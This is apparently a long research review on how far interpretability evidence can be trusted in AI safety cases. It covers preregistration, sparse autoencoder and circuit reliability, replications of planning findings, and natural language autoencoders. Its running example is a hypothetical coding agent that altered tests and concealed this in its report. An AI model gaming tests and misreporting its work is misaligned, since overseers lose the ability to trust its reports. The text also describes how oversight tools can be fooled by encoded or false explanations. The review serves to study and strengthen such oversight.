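The critics are right about the logic. A list of ten features would give the same likelihood ratio if the investigator drew it up after the search without being influenced by the result, but people are bad at avoiding that influence. *Don't Interfere with my Art*, a Bayesian Spectacles blog post that Wagenmakers co-wrote, describes how researchers count the same data twice. They notice a pattern that makes an explanation seem more likely, then formally test the explanation on the same data and become more confident again. People can't reset themselves to their state before they saw the data, as a robot could.

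### Research with nothing to register

Danielle Navarro, who builds computational models of learning and reasoning, has a more practical objection. In the Psychonomic Society's *Prediction, pre-specification and transparency*, she writes that very few of her analyses are genuinely confirmatory, because she seldom trusts her beliefs about a phenomenon enough to fix an analysis before seeing the data. She distinguishes three goals people have for preregistration. A short, honest note is enough to record a prediction. Controlling error rates requires an exact plan that the researcher never departs from. Navarro thinks preregistration is the wrong tool for showing others how the research went.

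She has no plan to register while she is building a model, and she would need dozens of registrations to document what she did. She prefers an open notebook, kept in a version-control system that saves each small change as a dated entry. Anyone who later wants to test her model can see which alternatives she passed over at each decision, and can then compare the model with serious rivals instead of weak ones.

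Wagenmakers and his co-author reply in the blog post that the first entry in such a notebook is already an informal preregistration. They agree that preregistration is less useful at this stage, but warn that a researcher who keeps revising a model until it fits has learned little from the fit and must validate the model on new data. Navarro also recommends held-out data and replication, so they disagree mostly about what to call the notebook and how much to trust researchers who don't keep one.

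The post also describes a compromise that Wagenmakers has used with other colleagues. They shuffled the key variable in a data set before giving it to a modeller, who could then choose a suitable model but could not steer it towards a result. A colleague of the coding-agent investigator could similarly shuffle the labels that mark reports as honest or false. The investigator would choose the layer, the tokens and the threshold, and the colleague would then restore the labels and run the analysis once.

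### Rubin's two arguments

Lakens and colleagues also appeal to Karl Popper, and Rubin argues that this is a mistake. Popper measured the severity of a test by

$$\frac{p(e\mid h,b)}{p(e\mid b)},$$

where $e$ is the evidence, $h$ the hypothesis and $b$ the background knowledge. How the researcher arrived at $h$ or chose $e$ does not enter into it. Popper also required a sincere attempt to refute the hypothesis, but by this he meant that $e$ should be improbable given $b$ and that an accepted rival theory should predict something else. Other scientists can judge both from the published test. A researcher could secretly run twenty tests, report one and invent the hypothesis afterwards, and the test could still be severe in Popper's sense. Rubin concludes that readers who follow Popper learn nothing about severity from a preregistration.

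This seems correct as a reading of Popper, but it doesn't help a safety reviewer much. Popper's ratio for the hypothesis that the agent conceals its failures and that one particular feature marks the concealment is about 600, whether the investigator chose the feature beforehand or found it among 20,000. The reviewer still has to ask whether anyone had a reason to single out that feature before it fired.

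Popper could also ignore researchers' private biases because he expected their rivals to attack the published work. Safety cases get much less of this criticism. Outsiders can't read the activations of a closed model such as Claude, and Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review of its argument.

Rubin's other argument accepts Mayo's idea of severity and concerns plans that researchers may change. Supporters of preregistration often call it "a plan, not a prison", and would allow a switch from Student's test to Welch's. But Mayo's severity depends on how the whole procedure would behave over many repetitions. Different samples would have led to different surprises and sensible changes, so nobody can count the tests in the procedure or calculate its error rate. Forbidding changes doesn't solve this, because the fixed test would be invalid for some samples. Rubin cites surveys that found departures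 from the plan in 59% to 93% of preregistered psychology studies and 84% of neuroscience articles.

Lakens suggests that peers can assess a change to the plan by asking which other analyses were defensible and whether they would have given different results. Rubin answers that this still ignores what researchers would have done with other samples. That is true, but having the plan and a list of changes makes the error rate less uncertain. They let a reader see, for example, that the researchers replaced one t-test with another, and run both. Otherwise, the reader can't tell whether the researchers tried one analysis or all 72 of those open to the coding-agent investigator.

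Interpretability researchers who change a plan can also commit to the new version and run it on new prompts the same afternoon, a remedy that isn't available in Rubin's examples. Rubin accepts that preregistration works where testers know a procedure well enough to specify it completely, as in industrial quality control. Testing one model on many prompts is similar in that the product stays the same and samples are easy to get, but nobody yet understands how SAEs go wrong as well as a factory inspector understands how a product does.

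There is little evidence that ordinary preregistration reduces selective analysis in practice. Choi cites one study that looked for such an effect and found none. Another study Choi cites estimated that nearly half the registrations in a large public registry remain unpublished. A prominent paper that credited preregistration and similar practices with making findings highly replicable was retracted, partly because that claim had not been preregistered.

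The evidence is better for Registered Reports, in which a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish before the researchers collect data. These report fewer positive results than other studies. Scheel and colleagues calculated that if the format made no difference, researchers who don't use it would have to be testing true hypotheses more than 90% of the time, with more than 90% power to detect them, which is implausible. But Waldron and Allen (2022) warn in *Not all pre-registrations are equal* that some preregistration formats let researchers reintroduce flexibility while still calling the work confirmatory.

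### A prediction that came out backwards

*Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (Richards, 2026) is a preregistered study of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Holonomy is the net rotation of a pair of reference directions after they are carried around a small closed loop, and it indicates how curved the space is. Richards predicted more holonomy in planes spanned by two active SAE features than in those spanned by one active and one inactive feature. The preregistration specified the analysis, the sample size, and a minimum difference of 25% for a result to count as material.

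On 390 text passages, the planes with two active features had about a quarter *less* holonomy (95% interval 14% to 36% less). Richards gave no verdict on another hypothesis, about the order of three kinds of plane, because the kinds overlapped too little for the comparison the plan required. Before the main measurements, Richards also noticed that the pilot estimate of variance came from the wrong point in the model, and recorded the correction.

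If the dates are right, Richards did not try several comparisons and publish the most surprising one. Readers can also use the plan to see what the study established. Its rule counted the prediction as "falsified" if the whole interval lay below a 25% increase, so a result of no difference would also have falsified it. The rule did not cover reversals. On Richards's logarithmic scale, the mirror image of a 25% increase is a 20% decrease, and the interval includes smaller decreases than that. There is therefore good evidence of some reduction, but it is unclear whether it is material by the study's own standard.

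Richards could not tell from the plan what the reversal meant. Later exploratory checks showed that the measuring procedure also stretched and sheared the reference directions. Differences in this distortion accounted for about 40% of the variation in the main comparison, so the result may partly reflect the procedure itself. Szollosi and Donkin could cite this study as a well-documented test of a quantity that nobody yet knows how to interpret.

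### Forty-two predictions

In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) trained small language models and tracked whether they applied a grammatical rule: after "Sue cried because", the next pronoun should be "she". One model trained on web text applied the rule to 94% of new examples by step 925, then lost it almost completely by step 3,500, though the training text still contained evidence for it. Li and Sreedhar proposed that a rule survives if the training text supports it often enough. They registered 42 predictions, of which 22 passed and 12 failed. The other eight could not be scored because a measurement or intervention failed a check Li and Sreedhar had set beforehand.

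Some of the successes are impressive. Turning all the examples of the pronoun rule into counterexamples eliminated the rule in all three training runs. For a second rule, the choice between "a" and "an", average accuracy fell at every step across six levels of editing, from 96% to zero. If the editing had no effect, that ordering would occur by chance once in 720 times.

The failed predictions matter just as much to a reader. Li and Sreedhar state in their abstract that one statistic, how often the training text shows a rule winning, predicts which rules survive. But their quantitative theory, which ranked rules by the ratio of supporting to competing examples, failed both its predictions. They then found that their counting method had missed girls' names in the web text entirely, and that a simpler count fitted the results. Without the ledger, they could have presented the simpler count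 as their theory all along. Instead, they left it to be tested later on training runs that they have set aside and not examined.

The paper's main result also began as a failed prediction. Li and Sreedhar expected that putting supporting examples back would restore the pronoun rule, but no run met their standard for recovery, even at three times the density that sustains the rule in other text. Because they had defined recovery before the test, this was a surprising confirmatory result rather than an exploratory finding. Their suggestion that early training determines which rules survive is exploratory, because they made it after seeing the result.

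The unscoreable predictions partly answer Rubin. At one level of editing, the changes damaged two unrelated abilities in two of the three runs, so Li and Sreedhar threw out the result, although it would have counted in their favour. They didn't need to invent a new analysis to do this because they already had a rule for invalid runs. They were less than perfectly strict about another prediction, that unrelated abilities would stay "within noise". They defined this as five percentage points only when scoring the prediction, though before calculating the verdict.

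### What a commit cannot prove

The plans for both studies are in the authors' own repositories, so readers can't fully verify that the plans came before the data. Li and Sreedhar write that readers can use theirs to check this for each registration, but in Git, the most common version-control system, the person making a commit can set its date and rewrite the repository's history before showing it to anyone. An independent registry puts its own public timestamp on a plan, as *Lessons learned* explains. Richards also placed the project in Zenodo, an outside archive, but the deposit contains the results as well as the plan, so its date doesn't show which came first.

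Even with a trustworthy date, researchers could have registered their plan after seeing the results. Psychologists call this "preregistering after the results are known", and it is easier with language models than with people. One of Li and Sreedhar's training runs takes about half an hour, and Richards's measurements are identical every time on the same system. A researcher could run everything in private, write a plan that matches the results, register it and run everything again.

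Nothing suggests that the researchers in either study saw the results before writing their predictions. The failed predictions are evidence against it, because a researcher who had seen the results would have had little reason to predict the opposite. A record with no failed predictions would deserve more suspicion, at least if the researchers were the only source for its dates.

### The value of a search record

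Even if the critics are right that the date of a hypothesis has no evidential force of its own, a reviewer of the coding agent's safety case still needs to know whether the investigator started from a reasoned list of ten features or examined every feature in the dictionary. The likelihood ratio is about 60 in the first case and about 1 in the second. A dated plan is useful evidence of which happened, and so is a complete notebook of the search, which an investigator can keep without having a hypothesis to register.

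Developers could often produce such a record with little extra work. Semi-automated agents did part of the open-ended investigation of Opus 4.6, and software can log every feature an agent opens and every prompt it runs. Anthropic could give such a log to METR, which could then count what the investigators had examined, ask for the same search on a model known to be harmless, and check whether the safety case describes the work accurately. In a dispute about analysis plans in physiology, Rasmussen, Bailey and Stewart (2026) similarly argue in *Transparency as the foundation of discovery* that the wording of a conclusion should match the type of study.

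Work done by hand is harder to record. A researcher who scrolls through two hundred feature labels and picks one has, in effect, searched all two hundred, but may record only that one in the notebook.

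## How well do findings about features and circuits survive closer tests?

A reviewer can use a complete log of a search to judge how hard an investigator had to look, but not whether the finding is true. Several groups have recently looked for flaws in common kinds of interpretability findings by running the tools on untrained networks, writing texts to make features activate wrongly, and repeating analyses with other reasonable settings.

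### Explanations of untrained networks

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found voxels that appeared to respond to the emotional scenes, because it didn't correct for the number of voxels tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmon" as a name for failures in which a full analysis of a system known to contain nothing relevant still produces an explanation.

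The simplest case in that paper is BERT, an early language model, with random weights in place of trained ones. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews. Some components of its activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance. A correction for multiple tests would remove the correlations, but the probe's success is real. A random network scrambles its input without destroying it, so a word like "awful" still leaves a trace that a probe can use. Comparing the probe with guessing therefore can't show whether training put the information there.

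The researchers therefore compare the trained network with randomised copies of itself. If $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the probe's accuracy on the real network and $T_b$ its accuracy on copy $b$ out of $B$, the p-value is

$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{b: T_b\ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}.$$

This test compared trained models with 100 randomised copies on three kinds of probe result. For sentiment, probes on every layer of trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable. The third result was an earlier finding that language models represent where places are on a map. In Pythia-160M, a small open model, a probe could predict about 45% of the variation in coordinates from the initial embeddings of the place names. Passing those embeddings through randomised layers lowered this to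 about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly. The finding survived because the last layers were far above the random baseline, but much of the location information was already in the initial embeddings.

An investigator could do something similar for the coding agent by randomising a copy of its weights, training a second SAE on the copy and running both on the suspicious transcript. If the second SAE also has a feature that somebody would label "concealing a mistake", the original feature may be responding only to the words in the transcript.

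The paper's larger proposal is to treat explanations as statistical estimates. A researcher first declares which questions an explanation should answer, what kinds of explanation are allowed and how to measure error. The best explanation $e$ is then the one with the lowest expected error,

$$L(e)=\mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mu}\big[D(q(\mathfrak C),S_e(q))\big],$$

where $q$ is a question drawn from the declared set $\mu$, such as what the network outputs when someone switches off a given component. $q(\mathfrak C)$ is the network's actual answer, $S_e(q)$ is the answer the explanation predicts, and $D$ measures the gap. Researchers would report the uncertainty of the estimate and test it against alternatives, including random networks. If incompatible explanations do equally well, they should report the whole set. More data won't always shrink that set. When either of two pathways is enough to produce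 a behaviour, a circuit containing only one of them can pass the usual tests.

The paper exempts exploratory work from this framework because such work is meant to generate hypotheses. That is reasonable while a finding is only a lead for further research, but the exemption should end once a developer cites the finding to support a claim.

### Random baselines for sparse autoencoders

Researchers often score an SAE feature's label by having a language model use it to predict which other texts will make the feature fire. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on randomly initialised Pythia models of many sizes. In many settings, the labels for these SAEs' features scored about as well as those for trained models. A high score therefore shows that a label predicts which texts make a feature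 fire, but the feature may still have nothing to do with what the model learned.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) limited what the SAE could learn and left the language model unchanged. In one version, every feature's direction had to stay close to its random starting point throughout training. This SAE scored 0.87 for label accuracy, against 0.90 for a normal one. On a causal test, in which researchers edit features to change one fact about a city (say, its country) without changing others (say, its language), it scored 0.73, against 0.72 for the normal SAE.

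This baseline is less random than "close to random" suggests, though, because its features could still learn a great deal. The rule required a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the starting direction, which leaves room for a similarity of about 0.6 with any other direction. Two random directions in the model they used, Gemma 2 2B, typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the causal score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. Training does improve the dictionary, but these scores aren't precise enough to show that it contains the model's own concepts. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the metrics and "not a verdict against SAEs".

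Their synthetic experiment is more relevant when a search for a feature finds nothing. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and most rare, and trained four types of SAE on them. Three types each recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones. SAEs trained on real activations may do better, because the artificial ones were crowded, with about 20 features active at once in 100 dimensions. But concealing a mistake is presumably rare in the text used to train an SAE, so the feature for it is among those most likely to be missing.

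### Attacking the label

A feature can fail a closer test even when the SAE is good and the model is well trained. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examined features that seem to represent reasoning. Researchers usually find these by comparing step-by-step solutions with ordinary text and keeping the features whose activity differs most. Ma and colleagues used this method to select the top 100 features for each of 22 combinations of model, layer and data set, using six open models with up to 12 billion parameters.

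Researchers took the tokens that most strongly activated each candidate reasoning feature and inserted a few of them into text that contained no reasoning. A feature for reasoning should not respond to this, but between 45% and 90% of the candidates did, depending on the combination. That range includes small effects; in the 14 main combinations, 23–66% of candidates showed a large effect (at least 0.8 standard deviations).

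The candidates that resisted went on to a harder test. Gemini 3 Pro, a language model, examined up to 20 of them per combination and guessed what each was detecting. It then wrote text in a similar style but with no reasoning in it, such as a chatty complaint about a coffee machine, which counted as a counterexample if the feature fired at more than half its maximum strength. It also paraphrased real pieces of reasoning, and a paraphrase counted as a counterexample if the feature stayed below a tenth of its maximum. Gemini tested 248 features, with up to ten rounds for each, and none met the criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openers like "Let's break down" or to the formal phrasing of textbook problems.

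Ma and colleagues suggest that SAE training favours recurring cues, such as the word "wait". Suppose every piece of reasoning contains the same cue, plus a pattern of total size 1 that differs from problem to problem. In an idealised SAE with a penalty of $\lambda=0.2$, any component smaller than $\lambda/2=0.1$ becomes zero. If the pattern is spread over four directions, about 84% of its components survive. If it is spread over 1,000, fewer than 0.2% do. A reasonably strong cue survives in both cases because it always occupies the same direction.

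The result of zero out of 248 depends on a strict definition. An adversary with ten attempts might find a case where the label fails for almost any feature, so the number would be more informative alongside results from the same attack on features whose meaning nobody disputes. Ma and colleagues also acknowledge that reasoning may be spread across many features, or that one feature may respond to both the cue and the reasoning. However, these caveats do not easily explain the result of the insertion test.

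### Measuring the dictionary

Developers could answer some of these worries by showing that their SAE scores well on a benchmark. The standard one is SAEBench, which Chanin (2026) audited in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* He rescored the same SAE with different random seeds, tracked the scores of SAEs during training, and compared scores with true quality on synthetic data where he knew the correct features.

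Two of the six metrics did badly. The first measures whether switching off the features for a concept damages a probe for that concept while sparing related probes. At the usual setting, its correlation with true quality was about zero. The second metric measures how well switching off features removes a misleading association from a probe. It ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained ones. When many features were switched off, both scores fell as training went on, as if an untrained SAE were better.

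The most reliable metric was a version of probing that uses 113 data sets instead of the original five. Rescoring the same SAE changed the result by only about 0.2%, but even this metric could not reliably distinguish close variants of one design. When Chanin trained four similar variants from three seeds each, a different variant ranked first for each seed on nine of the 34 scores he computed.

This audit is about tools, so it doesn't show that any particular finding about a model is wrong. Chanin also cites a result by Paulo and Belrose that is more relevant to findings. They trained the same SAE repeatedly on the same data with different seeds, and two runs shared only about 30% of their features. If the investigator's SAE has a feature for "concealing a mistake", a retrained copy may not have it. The feature could still be real, since each SAE may capture a different part of what the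 model represents.

### One behaviour, thousands of circuits

The circuit that GPT-2 small uses for indirect object identification is among the most closely studied. In this task, the model should continue "Anna and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave the bag to" with "Anna". In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Ajay Mahale asked whether two competent analysts would describe this circuit in the same way. One reason he asked is that the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the system's general logic, and a circuit is an obvious thing to include in that documentation.

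Mahale preregistered a grid covering seven choices an analyst must make, including how to score components, how to disable them and how to measure success. Every option came from a published implementation. One scoring method crashed on every run, which left 15,840 combinations, and 7,561 of those produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement of which layers dominate (early, middle or late) and how widely the work is spread (sparse, moderate or distributed).

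The flip rate is the probability that two different analyses, picked at random, lead to different statements. If $n_c$ of the $N$ analyses give statement $c$,

$$F=1-\frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}.$$

The flip rate was 0.73, against a preregistered limit of 0.20. The most common conclusion, reached in 41% of the analyses, was that early layers dominate and the computation is widely distributed. The second most common, reached in 28%, was that late layers dominate and the circuit is sparse. A regulator could receive either conclusion from an analyst who had done nothing wrong. Using the same measure of success throughout lowered the flip rate more than fixing any other choice, but only to 0.59.

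Much of this disagreement comes from differences in circuit size. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections, and the ten most important connections can be in late layers while the top 10,000 are mostly in early ones, without contradiction. Removing the size term from the statement lowers the flip rate to 0.57, with 48% of analyses choosing early layers and 44% late. If only one answer can be right, at least 52% of the analyses got it wrong. Comparing only circuits of equal size lowers the rate further, to 0.27, which seems the fairest measure of how often analysts contradict each other. Random circuits of the same sizes have a higher flip rate, 0.38, so the analyses do pick up something real about the model. The 0.27 is an average across sizes. Analyses that found circuits of 5,000 connections or more always produced the same statement, and all the disagreement came from smaller circuits,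 which are the ones a person could hope to understand.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) had already found similar instability with a narrower method in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, first posted in October 2025. They kept the settings fixed and changed the prompts, testing GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B on three standard tasks. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The average overlap was 0.56 when they resampled the original prompts with replacement, and about 0.79 when they used newly generated or paraphrased prompts. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its overlap under resampling exceeds 0.8.

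Part of the instability comes from the model itself. Méloux and colleagues calculated the exact causal effect of each connection in GPT-2 small and found that it typically varied between prompts by about half its average size. With the fast approximation that researchers normally use, the variation was larger than the average effect. Changing settings had an even greater effect. In one Llama task, the circuit from one configuration shared less than 9% of its connections with the most typical circuit. Some of these circuits were poor explanations to begin with, though, so it isn't surprising that they disagreed with each other. For indirect object identification in Llama, they gave a different answer from the full model on at least 69% of prompts.

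### Different circuits, same computation

The best reply to both studies is that different circuits may be equally good descriptions of one mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a copying task, in which a model given "A B C D … A B C" has to produce "D". The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to very common, plus a mixed control, and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models.

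Makou and colleagues tested each word-frequency band's circuit on the other bands and found that it worked there too, although the circuits for rare words were consistently larger and used different connections. A researcher who had looked only at those differences might have announced a separate mechanism for rare words. In the four larger models, a core of connections common to most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers could also swap internal activations between bands without disrupting the computation. A smaller repeat of the experiment on subject–verb agreement gave the same pattern.

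Makou and colleagues also tested whether their method would detect a separate mechanism if one existed. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed by direct intervention that the rules used different components. The method detected the difference. On the copying task, it could have missed a specialised advantage smaller than about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model.

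Mahale anticipated this reply and measured whether his circuits got the same prompts right. They agreed barely more often than expected by chance (Cohen's kappa was 0.015), and he concluded that they are not interchangeable. The low kappa doesn't settle the question, because two circuits that are each right on 95% of prompts will agree on about 90% by chance, so kappa mostly reflects whether their few mistakes coincide. His least accurate circuits were right only about half the time and hardly explain the behaviour.

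Makou and colleagues used one method, tuned to give faithful circuits, and changed the words, while Mahale changed the method. Together, the two studies suggest that a claim about what a model computes, such as that it copies whatever followed the earlier occurrence, can be much more reliable than a claim about where in the model this happens. A safety case usually needs the first kind of claim, but it needs the second if the developer plans to monitor or disable a particular component.

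### Findings that replicated, in whole or in part

Anthropic's best-known example of planning inside a model comes from rhyming poetry. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked to continue a couplet about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it, features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. Replacing those features at that point changed how the line ended. Anthropic found such features in about half the poems it examined. In a separate test on 25 poems, injecting a planned word made the line end with that word 70% of the time.

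In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) looked for planning in Qwen-3, a family of open models, at sizes from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. (Ameisen works at Anthropic.) They required an internal representation to cause the later word and shape the text leading up to it, which is a stricter standard than the presence of a feature. In simple sentences, models that plan have a feature for a coming word such as "accountant", and that feature causes them to write "an" instead of "a". The ability grew with model size, and models of 4 to 8 billion parameters had the beginnings of it. This is a good replication of the general claim, with a causal test, in models from another company. The rhyming result held up less well. Models often identified a rhyme ahead of time, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

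Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tested the rhyming experiment more directly on four models of 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. He used open transcoders (relatives of SAEs that approximate a model's MLP blocks) in seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme. One part of the original result replicated in all seven combinations. Replacing the rhyme features worked at only one position in the prompt. In two combinations the effect was large enough to change the text, raising the injected word's probability from almost nothing to 48% in one and 85% in the other.

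But steering had its greatest effect at or next to the end of the prompt, just before the rhyme, where the model could be improvising, whereas the original effect was at the line break. Random features also had their greatest effect at the end, although it was far smaller in those two combinations. Jacopin then tested the line break without the transcoders, replacing the entire activation there, in every layer, with one from a poem that rhymed differently. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. This rules out the explanation that he had steered the wrong features. He calls the result a boundary condition rather than a refutation, which fits Hanna and Ameisen's finding that planning grows with scale. Neither study tested Claude 3.5 Haiku itself.

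*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) repeated Anthropic's basic feature extraction and steering using Llama 3.1 8B and public SAEs, and got qualitatively similar results. However, it warns against generalising from the attractive examples that papers tend to show, and gives some less flattering ones.

Replication in a second model is still a limited test, because two models can share a quirk of training. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying how models change as they learn, gives the example of neurons that respond to a single class of image. Their selectivity turned out to be a side effect of training, though it had looked like a promising way to read a network. The paper presents work like that of Chen and colleagues (2025) as better evidence. They trained hundreds of small models and checked whether certain attention patterns correlated with particular behaviour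 on unfamiliar inputs. Developers can't train hundreds of frontier models, but they can check whether a feature and a behaviour appear together across saved checkpoints of a single model.

### Error rates by type of claim

These studies tested different claims in different ways, and the table keeps their results apart.

| Claim | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A layer of BERT learned to encode sentiment | 100 randomised copies (*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*) | No layer distinguishable from the copies |
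| A feature stands for reasoning | Inserted tokens (Ma and colleagues) | 45–90% of candidates responded |
| A feature that passed the token test stands for reasoning | Written counterexamples (Ma and colleagues) | 248 of 248 failed |
| Certain layers dominate a behaviour | Other defensible analyses, equal circuit size (*Explanation Multiplicity*) | 27% of pairs disagreed |
| Certain connections form the circuit | Resampled prompts (Méloux and colleagues) | Average overlap of 56% |
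| Circuits for rare and common words share a mechanism | Transfer and a shared core (Makou and colleagues) | At least 99% of performance in four of five models |
| A plan for the rhyme sits at the line break | Small open models (Jacopin) | Not found in any of seven combinations |

Averaging these results would not give a false-discovery rate for interpretability. Estimating that rate would require a random sample of reported findings and a way to tell whether each is true, but the researchers here mostly chose claims they had reason to doubt. Several also measured disagreement, which is not the same as error when more than one description can be correct.

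Defenders of current practice can fairly object that most of these models are tiny by today's standards. Anthropic's transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, while Jacopin's largest had 2.5 million. Better tools on larger models may give cleaner results, and the finding that planning grows with scale is some evidence for this. But Méloux and colleagues found circuits less stable in Llama 1B than in the much smaller GPT-2 small, so developers can't assume scale helps and should run the same tests on their own models.

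The coding agent case most resembles that of the reasoning features, because the investigator also attributed a complex behaviour to a single feature that fired on text about it. A reviewer should doubt the label "concealing a mistake" until someone has inserted the tokens that most strongly activate the feature into harmless reports and checked whether it fires. Ma and colleagues needed about an hour on one graphics card to find and test a hundred features this way.

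## How far can plain-language readings of activations be trusted?

Every SAE feature needs a label, and labels for complicated ideas such as reasoning often turn out to be wrong. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) turns a whole activation into a few sentences of English, so there are no features to label. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues published the method in May 2026 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. A month earlier, Anthropic had reported using half of it, the "activation verbalizer", on Claude Mythos Preview.

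NLAs suit exploration because they describe an activation without being asked a question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that this makes NLA output better evidence than answers from tools that take questions about an activation, since asking whether an agent is hiding something invites a plausible guess. Suppose the investigator applies an NLA at the token where the coding agent begins its report, and the resulting text describes a programming assistant that is summarising test results and knows it altered two of the tests. The investigator can confirm from the transcript that the agent is summarising test results, but no transcript records what the agent knows, which is the part someone making a safety case would want to cite.

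### From an activation to text and back

An NLA consists of two language models, which both start as copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* receives a fixed prompt in which an activation $h$ takes the place of one token, and writes an explanation $z$. The *reconstructor*, a copy cut off at the layer that $h$ came from, reads only $z$ and produces an estimate $\hat h$ of the original activation. Training tries to minimise the average squared error between $h$ and $\hat h$. Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE),

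$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb E\,\|h-\hat h\|_2^2}{\mathbb E\,\|h-\bar h\|_2^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. FVE is therefore one minus the reconstruction error divided by the variance of the activations. Always guessing the average would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. At 0.7, the squared error is 30% of what guessing the average would give.

A fresh copy of the model writes nonsense when given an activation in place of a word, so training begins with a warm start. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cut text snippets off at random points and asked another model, Claude Opus 4.5, what a language model must be "thinking about" at each cut. The verbalizer learns to produce Claude's text from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from Claude's text. Claude never sees the activation, so its text is a guess based on the snippet.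 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases.

After the warm start, reinforcement learning (RL) rewards the verbalizer more when its explanation of an activation leads to a smaller reconstruction error. A penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting too far from its earlier writing. The reconstructor keeps learning from the new explanations. The warm start typically gives an FVE of 0.3–0.4, and RL raises it to 0.6–0.8.

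### A good score without a true description

This objective does not require the explanation to be true. If a verbalizer swapped "London" and "Paris" in everything it wrote, and the reconstructor learned to swap them back, the FVE would be the same, even though every description of a story set in London would place it in Paris. The same is true of any other reversible code.

Only the warm start and the penalty keep the text close to ordinary English, and neither involves checking it against the facts. In some early runs without a warm start, FVE rose while the text became garbled.

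Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstruction tests whether an explanation contains enough information to identify an activation, and that an explanation can pass this test while describing the activation wrongly. In the same way, a friend can find your house from "the red one by the oak" even if the tree is an ash.

### Anthropic's own checks

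Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing explanations, reordering their points or translating them into French. These changes lowered FVE only slightly, so the reconstructor doesn't seem to rely on secret patterns in the wording. This check can't detect a code made of false content, though, because a faithful translation would preserve false claims, such as that the London stories are set in Paris.

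They also measured *confabulation*, the invention of false details. Claude Haiku 4.5 extracted claims from explanations of Opus 4.6's activations and compared them with the text Opus had been reading. Claims about the general theme were right more often than specific ones. Outside researchers quote Anthropic's figures as 64% correct for themes, 28% for named entities and 24% for details. Many false claims were close to the truth. For example, when the passage was about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a particular chronicle that the passage did not mention.

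The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during RL, even though the explanations became more informative on five tests with known answers. Some of those gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% in classifying texts.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims recurring in the explanations of neighbouring tokens were more often true than claims that appeared once. They also found that deleting a true claim damaged the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one, but the results were so noisy that they call the reconstructor only a weak check on any single claim.

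In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic relied on whether a reading recurred across tokens. This is a reasonable way to filter out random errors, but a verbalizer with a systematic bias would repeat the same mistake at every token.

### Starting from falsehoods

Outside researchers tested how much the explanations depend on the guesses in the warm start. They trained several NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, changing only the text Claude supplied.

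In one test, every piece of warm-start text ended with the Roman senator Cato's call to destroy Carthage. After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably added this call to its explanations, so the claim would easily have passed a recurrence check, even though it presumably reflected no goal of Qwen's. RL then removed it completely within the first 12% of training. In a harder version, Claude wove a love of Carthage into its descriptions. Mentions of Carthage fell to 9% of explanations within 100 steps and to two in a thousand by the end, neither of them admiring.

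These results are encouraging for the method. Explanations have a length limit, and praise of Carthage uses up words without helping the reconstructor tell activations apart. RL can therefore remove a bias that is useless for reconstruction.

RL did much less to correct falsehoods that were related to the text. For the main experiment, the researchers told Claude to write statements that were connected to each snippet but false. An NLA warm-started on these statements had an FVE of 0.33, against 0.61 for a normal one. RL almost closed the gap, raising the scores to 0.68 and 0.70. Yet when a language model judged the claims on 1,000 new texts, it rated few of them plausible, meaning roughly that they fit the text. RL had raised the plausible share only from 0.08% to 0.7% for the NLA started on false statements, and had lowered it from 21% to 7.6% for the normal one.

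So the normal NLA made about eleven times as many plausible claims as the other, but judged by FVE the two were nearly equal. One likely reason is that Claude usually quoted the last words of the snippet correctly even when told to write only falsehoods. Another NLA, whose warm start described only the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67, so a few correct words may account for much of the score. The false claims may also have varied regularly with the text in a way the reconstructor learned to decode, as in the swapped-cities example.

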